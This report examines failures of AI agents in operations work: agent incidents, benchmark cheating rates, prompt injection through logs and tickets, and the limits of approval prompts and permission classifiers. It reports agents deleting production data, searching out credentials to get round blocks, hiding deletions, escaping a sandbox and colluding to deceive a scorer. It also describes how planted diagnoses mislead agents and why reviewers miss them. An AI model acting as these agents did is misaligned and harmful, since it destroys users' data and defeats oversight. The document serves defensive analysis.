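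The last failure involved an agent that shut down virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared hardware. It was supposed to shut down each machine only after the machine had passed five safety checks. Once, the logging service failed when the agent had finished three of them. The agent should have stopped and asked for help, but it recalled an earlier safe shutdown, treated the new case as similar, and shut the machine down. A program outside the model that blocked shutdowns until all five checks had passed would have prevented this.

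Microsoft reports no customer harm from any of the four incidents. It has a commercial reason to describe them, because it uses them to introduce the safeguards in a product it sells. But a vendor gains little by inventing embarrassing failures, and Microsoft names a specific cause for each one.

### What the counts can and cannot show

Larger collections of incidents exist, but an organisation cannot use them to estimate how likely such a failure is. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model classified 622 of them as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as credential misuse, and a report can belong to several categories. About 79% of the incidents did negligible or minor harm, while 121 did severe harm, meaning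 harm that was critical or could not be undone. The project warns that the reports are unverified, and many had nothing to do with live systems.

The collection's main gap is that it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 622 destructive actions would amount to about one in every 1,600 sessions if agents ran a million sessions, but about one in 1.6 million if they ran a billion. The collection also has no matching count of deletions by the engineers and scripts that agents replace, so it can't show whether agents are more dangerous. A rise in reports from one month to the next might mean only that more people were using agents.

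Anthropic's records of nearly a million tool calls show how many actions were irreversible, but not how many were mistakes, and they cover a different group of users. For both reasons, they do not supply the missing number.

People are also more likely to report failures they can see. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the Replit and PocketOS deletions, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week. A user whose agent quietly sends a screenshot to an outside website may never find out, and so can't report it. Credential misuse makes up only 1.4% of the published reports, but it is probably one of the easiest failures to miss.

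Controlled tests solve part of this problem because the tester counts every run, including the uneventful ones. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

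Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With so few scenarios, small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The plausible range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

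In a test scenario close to real operations work, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they assemble software. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent that does this in a test could plausibly do the same on a company's live storage.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the general argument in its title. The best support for it is an incident Faisal describes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the sandbox meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In this case, cheating on a test did reach another company's live system, but the test called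 for hacking skills, so the incident is weaker evidence about an agent whose job is to restart servers.

The scores are indirect evidence about operations. Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, and nobody knows how often normal operations work offers similar shortcuts, so a 0.8% score does not mean that eight in every thousand production tasks will go wrong. The score also does not account for the agent's permissions, which determine how much damage it can do.

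The score also doesn't cover honest mistakes. The shutdown at Microsoft looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to game a task, and a model that never cheats could still make the same error. An organisation choosing between two models has good reason to prefer the one with the much lower score, but it cannot use the score to decide how much access to grant.

### Were these ordinary access mistakes?

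Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused its outage is partly right, and a similar point applies to Replit and PocketOS. Replit kept test and live data together, and PocketOS had a token with far broader permissions than its purpose required. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, called the poorly supervised agent only one factor in the PocketOS incident. Engineers and faulty scripts have also deleted live databases, and the same precautions limit the damage.

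The claim does less to explain why the permissions were used that way. If PocketOS had been running a fixed script in staging, with the same token in the same forgotten file, the script would have encountered the mismatched credential, printed an error and stopped, without searching for another credential. If the agent had acted as it did but the token could only change domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. Either change would have saved the database, so the agent's behaviour and the token's permissions were both causes.

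Comparing the agent with a human engineer is harder, because people also improvise. Railway argues in its changelog that a human "hesitates before a bad command" while an agent "calls the next tool". Railway had an interest in focusing attention on the agent, and plenty of people have typed a destructive command without hesitating. Still, an engineer with a login problem in staging would probably have asked a colleague before using an unfamiliar token to delete a volume.

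Microsoft's shutdown case does not fit Amazon's claim at all. The agent's role correctly allowed it to shut down machines, so a review of access rights would have found nothing to fix. Microsoft summed up the case as "Right authority, wrong action." The image case fits only loosely, because many development machines can reach the whole internet, and this causes little trouble as long as the programs on them contact only the addresses their authors chose.

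The companies making these arguments also have a commercial interest in them. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if people blame a role instead of an agent. A later dispute also concerned Amazon's wording. In March 2026, after several serious outages on Amazon's shopping site, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the phrase from the document before the meeting to discuss it.

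Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. An engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an out-of-date internal wiki. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, replied that this was hardly a defence, since one person with bad information could still break production. Removing the agent's permissions would not have prevented this incident, because the engineer made the change.

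For an organisation deciding what to fix, permissions matter more than blame. Replit, Amazon, Railway and Microsoft all responded with controls outside the model, which will also limit the damage from a script or a tired engineer. Agents do add a risk, however. A powerful token in an old file may cause no trouble for years if every program nearby has a fixed job. Once an agent can search those files for a way round an obstacle, the organisation has to count every credential it could find, as well as those it was given, among the agent's permissions.

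| Case | Task and permission | Trigger and action | Damage and recovery | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app, with write access to one database for testing and live use | Trigger unclear; the agent deleted live data during a code freeze | Records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies; the user recovered the data manually | A separate live database that the agent could not change |
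| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Changing a live system, with an operator's overly broad role | By the Financial Times account, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment; Amazon blames the role | A reported 13-hour interruption, which Amazon calls brief; service resumed | A separate role for the agent, without permission to delete environments |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine staging task, with an account-wide token from an unrelated file | A credential did not match; the agent deleted a production volume | Days of disruption for rental businesses; Railway recovered the data | A token limited to domain changes; a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible |
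| Microsoft: self-obtained credential | Preparing a code change, with a short-lived GitHub credential | The credential expired; the agent obtained and saved new ones | No reported harm; the failure occurred in a test | A login process outside the agent's reach |
| Microsoft: image sent outside | Interpreting a screenshot, with open internet access | The agent had no image-reading tool; it used an outside service | A test image left Microsoft's control | A network that blocks unapproved destinations |
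| Microsoft: memorised secret | Investigating a fault, with access to a customer's repository | The agent found a credential; it quoted and saved it | Extra copies of the secret in a report and in memory | A filter that removes secrets before the model reads them |
| Microsoft: machine shut down | Shutting down machines after five checks, with permission to do so | Logging failed after the third check; the agent relied on a past case | One machine shut down without full checks; no reported customer harm | A program outside the model that requires all five checks |

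## Why can text in a log or ticket take over an agent?

An outsider without a password can cause damage like the deletions at Replit and PocketOS by writing text where an agent will read it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions in the text it reads as if they came from its user.

### One stream of text

The harness assembles the prompt as a single sequence of text. It labels which parts come from the user and which from a command's output, but the labels are also text in that sequence. Developers train models to give priority to the parts labelled as instructions, and models usually do. Nothing outside the model enforces that priority, so a sentence in a log can still change the next tool call.

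Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs pasted those commands into their own queries. Programmers largely solved it by sending the query and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as commands. The language models that companies use as agents have no separate input for data.

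A strict separation would also remove abilities that people want. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a bug report, finds that it depends on another report, and summarises both. The text it read changed what it did, and the user probably welcomes that. An agent also has to follow a tool's documentation to use it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an attack differs from these cases in where the text came from and how much it changes the task. But agents have poor information about where text came from. A web browser tracks which site supplied a script, whereas a single line of a log can mix the words of the program's author with those of a stranger.

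### Where outsiders can write

Operations agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote. A web server's log typically records the address each visitor requested, the page they came from and the name of their browser. The visitor's software supplies all three, so the visitor can put any text there. After a failed login, the log often contains whatever the person typed as a username. Error messages are especially likely to include text from outsiders, because engineers need to see the input that caused the error.

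*Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a 2026 paper on agents that investigate break-ins, assumes that attackers can write text that appears word for word in the logs. The paper also points out that cloud providers are right to record this text faithfully, even though every program that reads the log then receives it. Deleting it at the source would destroy evidence that investigators need.

Customers write support tickets, which may now go directly to an agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's Detectr, which looks for outages in customer support messages, product forums and social media posts, some of which anyone with an account can write. Detectr sends reports to engineering teams, so an injection in one of these sources would have to mislead the teams before it changed anything.

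Code repositories and software packages come with descriptions and instructions written by their publishers. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, the blogger veganmosfet (2026) asked agents running on two 2026 models to summarise a repository, with approval prompts switched off. (RCE, or remote code execution, is running a program on someone else's machine.) A short introductory file led the agents into solving a series of challenges, during which they downloaded and ran untrusted code without inspecting it properly. This shows that the attack can work on recent models, but not how often it does.

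### Misleading an agent through its own logs

The study closest to operations work is *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), where AIOps means the use of AI for IT operations. It tested whether an outsider could mislead an agent through telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request records that a system keeps about itself. The attacker knew nothing about the target's internal workings and could use only its public interface.

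In the attack, a program first listed the pages and forms on the site that accept input. It then sent requests likely to fail, such as requests for nonexistent pages, with the attacker's text in every field it could safely alter. On the test social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 telemetry entries. The many errors also set off an alert that started the agent, which then read the logs to find the cause.

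The planted text read like a diagnosis, with a plausible cause for the errors the attacker had just created and a repair that would weaken the system. The researchers tried three such repairs: adding a software source the attacker controls, returning to a version with known security holes, and loosening a security setting.

Pasquini and colleagues combined these repairs with three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site), two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They tried each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. On average, the agent proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time. This figure measures wrong decisions, not completed break-ins. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

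The attack worked least often on the hotel site (82%), where outsiders could write only to the record of web addresses and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. It succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. When agents started on a schedule, without any alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

The researchers also tried ten ordinary injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, on the combination that was easiest to attack. All of them failed, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half the trials. The agents distrusted a command in a log but accepted a false explanation, perhaps because they were reading the log to find an explanation.

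Agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the web server. The same text can also reach a model if a person copies and pastes the log into it.

A current model would probably accept the planted diagnosis less often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which date from 2024 and 2025. But a model that is very good at refusing commands can still accept a false explanation. Claude repeatedly misread cache failures at Anthropic although nobody was trying to mislead it.

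### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic tests its models for prompt injection in coding, web browsing and operating a computer through its screen. Coding is the closest of these to operations work, because the agent reads files and command output.

An attack's chance of success depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

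Anthropic published a safety report, called a system card, with Claude Fable 5 in June. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The February test probably used weaker attacks, since none of them succeeded against the older Opus 4.6.

Also in June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported. The card's summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous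 models to follow some malicious instructions.

Repeated attempts can make a success likely even when each attempt has a low chance of working. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

We can check this formula against Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. For ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.953^10, or 38.2%.

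| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Measured by Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate at 100 attempts is much lower than the formula predicts, probably because real attempts are not independent. If 20 attacks on a task have failed, the model probably handles that task well, and the next 80 are less likely to work. Even so, the attacker's success rate with 100 attempts was about 13 times the rate with one.

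An attacker gets one attempt at an operations agent each time the agent reads the planted text. If the agent opens the log a few times a day, an attacker who sends a million requests may get only a few attempts a day. But sending requests costs almost nothing, so the attacker can continue for months and needs to succeed only once.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information outside the system. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can plant text that leads the agent to look up the data and send it to an address the attacker controls. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 attacks on real AI products, including ones that extracted data from Microsoft Copilot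 and Claude Code.

A production agent usually has all three because its job requires them. To find out why a shop's checkout is failing, it may read customers' addresses in orders and passwords in configuration files. It also reads logs and tickets, which contain text written by strangers. Because it needs to report what it finds or fetch a fix, it can post to a chat channel, submit a code change or contact an outside service.

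Outward channels are easy to overlook. An agent that can only fetch web pages can still send out private data by putting it in the address it requests. Microsoft's agent used an outward channel when it sent a screenshot to a text-recognition website. The outward channel is often the easiest of the three to remove, by limiting which network destinations the agent can reach.

Blocking outgoing connections would not prevent every attack. In the telemetry experiment, one of the harmful repairs was to loosen a security setting. That attack needs no private data or outgoing connection, only untrusted text and an agent with permission to change the system. The agent acts as a confused deputy, using its broad permissions for someone who lacks them.

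### Training and filters

Developers train models to recognise and ignore injected instructions, and the recent test results suggest that this helps. Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore them, because its response to a given text is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the model to a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, so an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a component.

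An organisation can also run a filter that checks text before the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters on their planted diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85%. None flagged a harmless line. The filters probably missed the attacks because they are designed to detect commands, and the planted text looked like ordinary troubleshooting advice.

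The researchers then built AIOpsShield, which filters text by its source rather than its meaning. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through the application's inputs and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, so a log entry about a failed login might identify the user only as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user causes many errors.

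AIOpsShield stopped every attack in the experiment and had little effect on the agent's performance when there was no attack. The agent completed 18 of 36 benchmark runs without the filter and 17 with it. These runs covered only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured port and a missing database user, and neither depended on what a customer had typed.

AIOpsShield's filter can hide some faults from the agent. In the invented payment example, the problem was an empty currency field on one order. If outsiders can influence that field, the filter might replace its contents with a label such as "Currency#7", and the agent could not tell that the field was blank. An engineer could still check the raw log, which AIOpsShield leaves unchanged.

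AIOpsShield also misses any field the marker never reached, and it may fail on logs without a regular structure. It does not protect against a malicious tool or a poisoned document. Support tickets are even harder to protect this way, because the agent needs the customer's words to act on the ticket, and labels would replace them.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes a less drastic approach, in which the harness would keep facts recorded by the cloud provider apart from text supplied by outsiders. It would shorten the outside text, mark where it begins and ends, and tell the model to treat it as data. This keeps more information but again relies on the model to follow that instruction. The prototype links events using only the provider's facts and does not yet include the other measures.

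### Fixing the plan before reading

A different approach, called plan-then-execute, is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. A model writes the complete plan from the user's request, and a separate component carries it out. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, explain that text the agent reads later cannot add a step to the plan.

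Suppose an agent answers tickets about late orders. Its plan is to read the ticket, extract the order number, look up that order and reply to the sender. A customer might write text meant to make the agent email the full customer list to someone, but the plan has no step for that. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving each step only the tool it needs, so the agent cannot send email while reading the ticket.

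A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes between the steps. An attacker could put another customer's order number in the ticket, and the agent would follow its plan exactly and send the attacker that customer's details.

Del Rosario and colleagues also describe a design with two models. One does the planning and has no access to the ticket. The other only reads the ticket and returns an order number in a fixed format. This keeps planted sentences from reaching the planning model, but they could still cause the second model to return another customer's order number, which would also fit the format.

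To stop that leak, the system has to control where each piece of data goes. CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs from 2025, have the agent write its plan as a short program. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that standard security methods can analyse the program's control flow (which steps run, and in what order) and its data flow (which information reaches which step). For example, a rule could allow an order's details to go only to the email address on that order. The system would then block the reply to the attacker, whatever the ticket said. ACE, a related framework that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, checks the whole plan against fixed information-flow rules before running it in an isolated environment.

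These designs need someone to write the correct rules, which is difficult when each request is different. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a bug report and then to summarise it. The second task needs no permission to write, so the rules should change between the two requests. But by then the agent may have read untrusted text, and that text could mislead a system that works out new rules from the whole conversation.

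The designs also assume that each tool has a clear purpose. "Look up an order" and "reply to the sender" are easy to write rules for. But a shell command can read a file, send it somewhere and delete it in one line, so a rule for the shell tool as a whole can take little account of what a particular command will do.

### Why diagnosis fits a fixed plan badly

Tickets about late orders need roughly the same steps every time, but the steps for finding an unknown fault vary. In the case of the stuck payment queue, the log led to an order, the order's database row led to an earlier part of the log, and a warning there led to the checkout page. A planner could have planned the first two lookups in advance by leaving a blank for the order number, but it had no reason to plan an inspection of the checkout page's code until someone had read the warning.

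Del Rosario and colleagues describe designs in which an agent revises its plan as results come in. But if the planner reads the results, text planted in them can influence the new plan. An agent that replans after every query loses most of the protection of a fixed plan. Pasquini and colleagues also say that defences based on rules or expected behaviour do not transfer easily to incident response.

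A team could still let the agent investigate freely with tools that change nothing, then accept only a structured proposal for the repair, such as a playbook's name and the service to run it on. Microsoft's network agents already use playbooks to make repairs. But planted text could lead an agent to choose a harmful playbook, such as a rollback to an insecure version, so the system that receives the proposal would need to check it against information that outsiders cannot write, such as a list of versions with known security holes.

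*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another partial measure, which is to divide diagnosis into four stages and log each one. Engineers can then identify the stage that failed and rerun the work from there with a correction. This could help a team trace a false diagnosis to the stage where planted text entered, but it does not keep such text out.

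## How much protection does a person in the middle give?

Many organisations guard against wrong guesses and planted text by putting a person between the model and the live system. The person either runs every command by hand (copy-paste mediation) or approves each tool call (an approval gate). Both stop an agent from acting while nobody is there. They protect much less against a harmful command that looks reasonable, because the person often has only the model's account of the problem to judge it by.

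### Running a command and approving one

| What could go wrong | The person runs every command | The person approves every command |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes hundreds of changes unattended | Blocked, because nothing happens until the person acts | Blocked, unless the person switches to blanket approval |
| The model uses a credential it found | Mostly blocked, because the model can't search for one and the person would have to use it | Passes with one click, and the prompt may not show where the credential came from |
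| A plausible but wrong command | Passes if the person sees nothing wrong with it | Passes on the same condition, with less effort |
| A misleading diagnosis | Passes, and may rest on too little pasted evidence | Passes, and may rest on evidence the person never read |
| An injected suggestion | Passes if the person relays it in good faith | Passes if the person approves it in good faith |

The two arrangements differ most over credentials. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the database. A model in a chat window could have suggested the deletion, but a person would have had to find a way to do it, and would probably have noticed in the process that the volume was in production. With an approval prompt, a person could have refused the request, but only if they recognised what the volume contained. Anthropic's *How we built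 Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar search by an agent inside the company, which hit a login error and began looking through configuration files for other tokens.

An approval prompt can also leave out the information that would show an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so someone who sees only that request has no reason to refuse. Someone running every command by hand would have run the one that copied the rows, though they might not remember it by the time they sent the file.

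### Advice relayed in good faith

People rarely notice when an agent they are working with has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic jobs with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, an agent recommended a malicious software package to a programmer. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem. The figure rose to 25% when an alert interrupted the work at the suspicious output.

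Technical expertise did not help participants notice problems. With only the disclaimer, 6.8% of those with advanced technical skills noticed one, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that experts checked the quality of the agent's work and assumed the process behind it was sound. The participants had nothing real to lose, so an engineer working on a live system might be more careful, though an engineer dealing with an outage would also have less time.

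Bad advice can cause harm this way even without an attacker. In March 2026, The Information reported that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum, and that the agent had posted its answer there without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the answer was wrong, and an employee who acted on it exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro, and nearly two according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

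The Meta agent exceeded its authority by posting its answer without letting the engineer read it first, but the post itself exposed nothing. The exposure happened because an employee who could make the change believed the advice and acted on it, so having a person between the agent and the system did not stop the mistake. Taking permissions away from the agent would not have prevented this, just as it would not have stopped the Amazon engineer who followed advice from an outdated wiki.

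### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem much more willing to push back on a whole proposal than on a single command.

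Many users have also stopped seeing some of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

To test whether people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

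Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most of the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But two academic experiments also found that people let through many harmful requests.

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common harmful requests were | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
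| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Some of the agent's actions were unwanted, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants could set rules in advance for each kind of action: always allow, always ask or never allow. They chose "always ask" for 81% of their rules, but approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about.

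The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but Anthropic's figure probably differs from the others partly because harmful requests were rarer in its test. People who see a harmful request every second or third time learn to look for them. An engineer supervising a production agent may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one, which is closer to the conditions Anthropic tested.

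Reviewers approved fewer harmful requests when they had better information, according to an experiment by Hossain and colleagues that compared four displays with 20 reviewers each. They approved 55% of harmful requests with a short description of the action, 43% when they also saw the exact details of the command, and 33% with the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24% when the display linked those same facts into one statement of what the action would do, such as sending a file built from raw invoice rows. With so few reviewers, the drop from 33% to 24% is uncertain. Approval of harmless requests also fell from 92% to 86% across the four displays, so some of the added caution was misplaced.

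Developers' descriptions of their own habits fit these results. Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. How carefully someone reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check a request to run a command. This matters in operations, where a command can delete data without leaving any code to review.

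Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. In the same survey, 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without reading them closely.

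### An automatic checker in the person's place

If people approve so much, a second model might review tool calls better. Claude Code's auto mode sends risky tool calls to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions lengthened.

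For an earlier, harder test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

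An outside test on operations work found far more errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files. When an agent tried to act on something outside the task's limits, Claude Code's checker approved the action in 13 of 24 cases, the checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code in 28 of 35, and the one in OpenAI's Codex in 78 of 84.

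These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89% because Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allowed it because the request did not say whose files to delete. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers approved between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions that had depended on an unstated rule. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

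The person who wrote the request often knows a limit that it leaves out, which is a human reviewer's main advantage over an automated checker. An engineer knows which files are theirs and that a server that looks unimportant runs the payroll. But the engineer has to remember this when the approval prompt appears, whereas a limit written into the request applies to every later action.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands, unless reviewers have few enough changes to examine each one properly.

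### How long review takes

If an agent makes 300 tool calls during an incident and an engineer spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the review takes 50 minutes, during which the engineer can do little else. The total review time is the number of calls multiplied by the share that needs review and the time per review.

Ten seconds is a realistic time for a glance. Participants in Yan's experiment who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median was 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the best display.

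| Share of the 300 calls needing review | Calls reviewed | At 10 seconds | At 16 seconds | At 33 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 50 min | 80 min | 165 min |
| 50% | 150 | 25 min | 40 min | 82.5 min |
| 20% | 60 | 10 min | 16 min | 33 min |
| 5% | 15 | 2.5 min | 4 min | 8.3 min |

An engineer who reviews every call carefully would spend nearly three hours on an incident that customers want fixed in minutes. An engineer who reviews only 15 calls can spend more than 30 seconds on each, instead of ten, and still finish in under nine minutes.

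An engineer who reviews fewer calls can also catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose one of the 300 calls is dangerous and is equally likely to come at any point. Assume, from Anthropic's figures, that the engineer has a 17% chance of catching it during the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance after that. The average chance is (50 × 17% + 250 × 5%) ÷ 300, or 7%. Now suppose a sorting step passes only 15 calls to the engineer, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time. The chance of catching it is 90% × 17%, or about 15%. The shorter list does worse only if the sorting step misses the dangerous call more than about 59% of the time.

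Both percentages are low, and their exact values depend on testers who may not resemble on-call engineers. The difference between them matters more, because it shows that asking for approval of every call can make a system less safe as well as slower.

Copying by hand limits the number of commands differently, by making each one slow. At three minutes per round trip, as in the payment example, 300 calls would take 15 hours, so the engineer asks for far fewer. Repetition is then less likely to dull the engineer's attention, but there is also less evidence for the diagnosis.

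### What pasting exposes

A person who copies text to a model can leak data. In the payment example, the log might contain customers' names and email addresses, and the worker's startup lines might include the password for the payment provider. An engineer who copies 200 lines in a hurry sends all of it to the company that runs the model. Wu and colleagues found that 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, and that more concerned developers were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before prompting. Doing this by eye during an outage is unreliable because an access token looks like the many other random strings in a log.

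Direct access also sends data to the provider, but a harness can remove known secrets first and connect only to a provider the company has a contract with. A browser chat accepts whatever the engineer pastes, possibly under a personal account. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who decides whether data is safe to share before opening the tool, and doesn't use it for anything sensitive. That rule is sensible for planned work, but an engineer investigating an outage may not know what a log contains until after pasting it.

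Pasted commands also run with the engineer's own permissions, which are often broad because on-call engineers have to deal with whatever breaks. If the model mistakenly suggests a command that deletes the live queue instead of the test one, and the engineer pastes it, the command will run because the engineer is allowed to delete queues. The same command would fail if an agent ran it under a separate read-only role.

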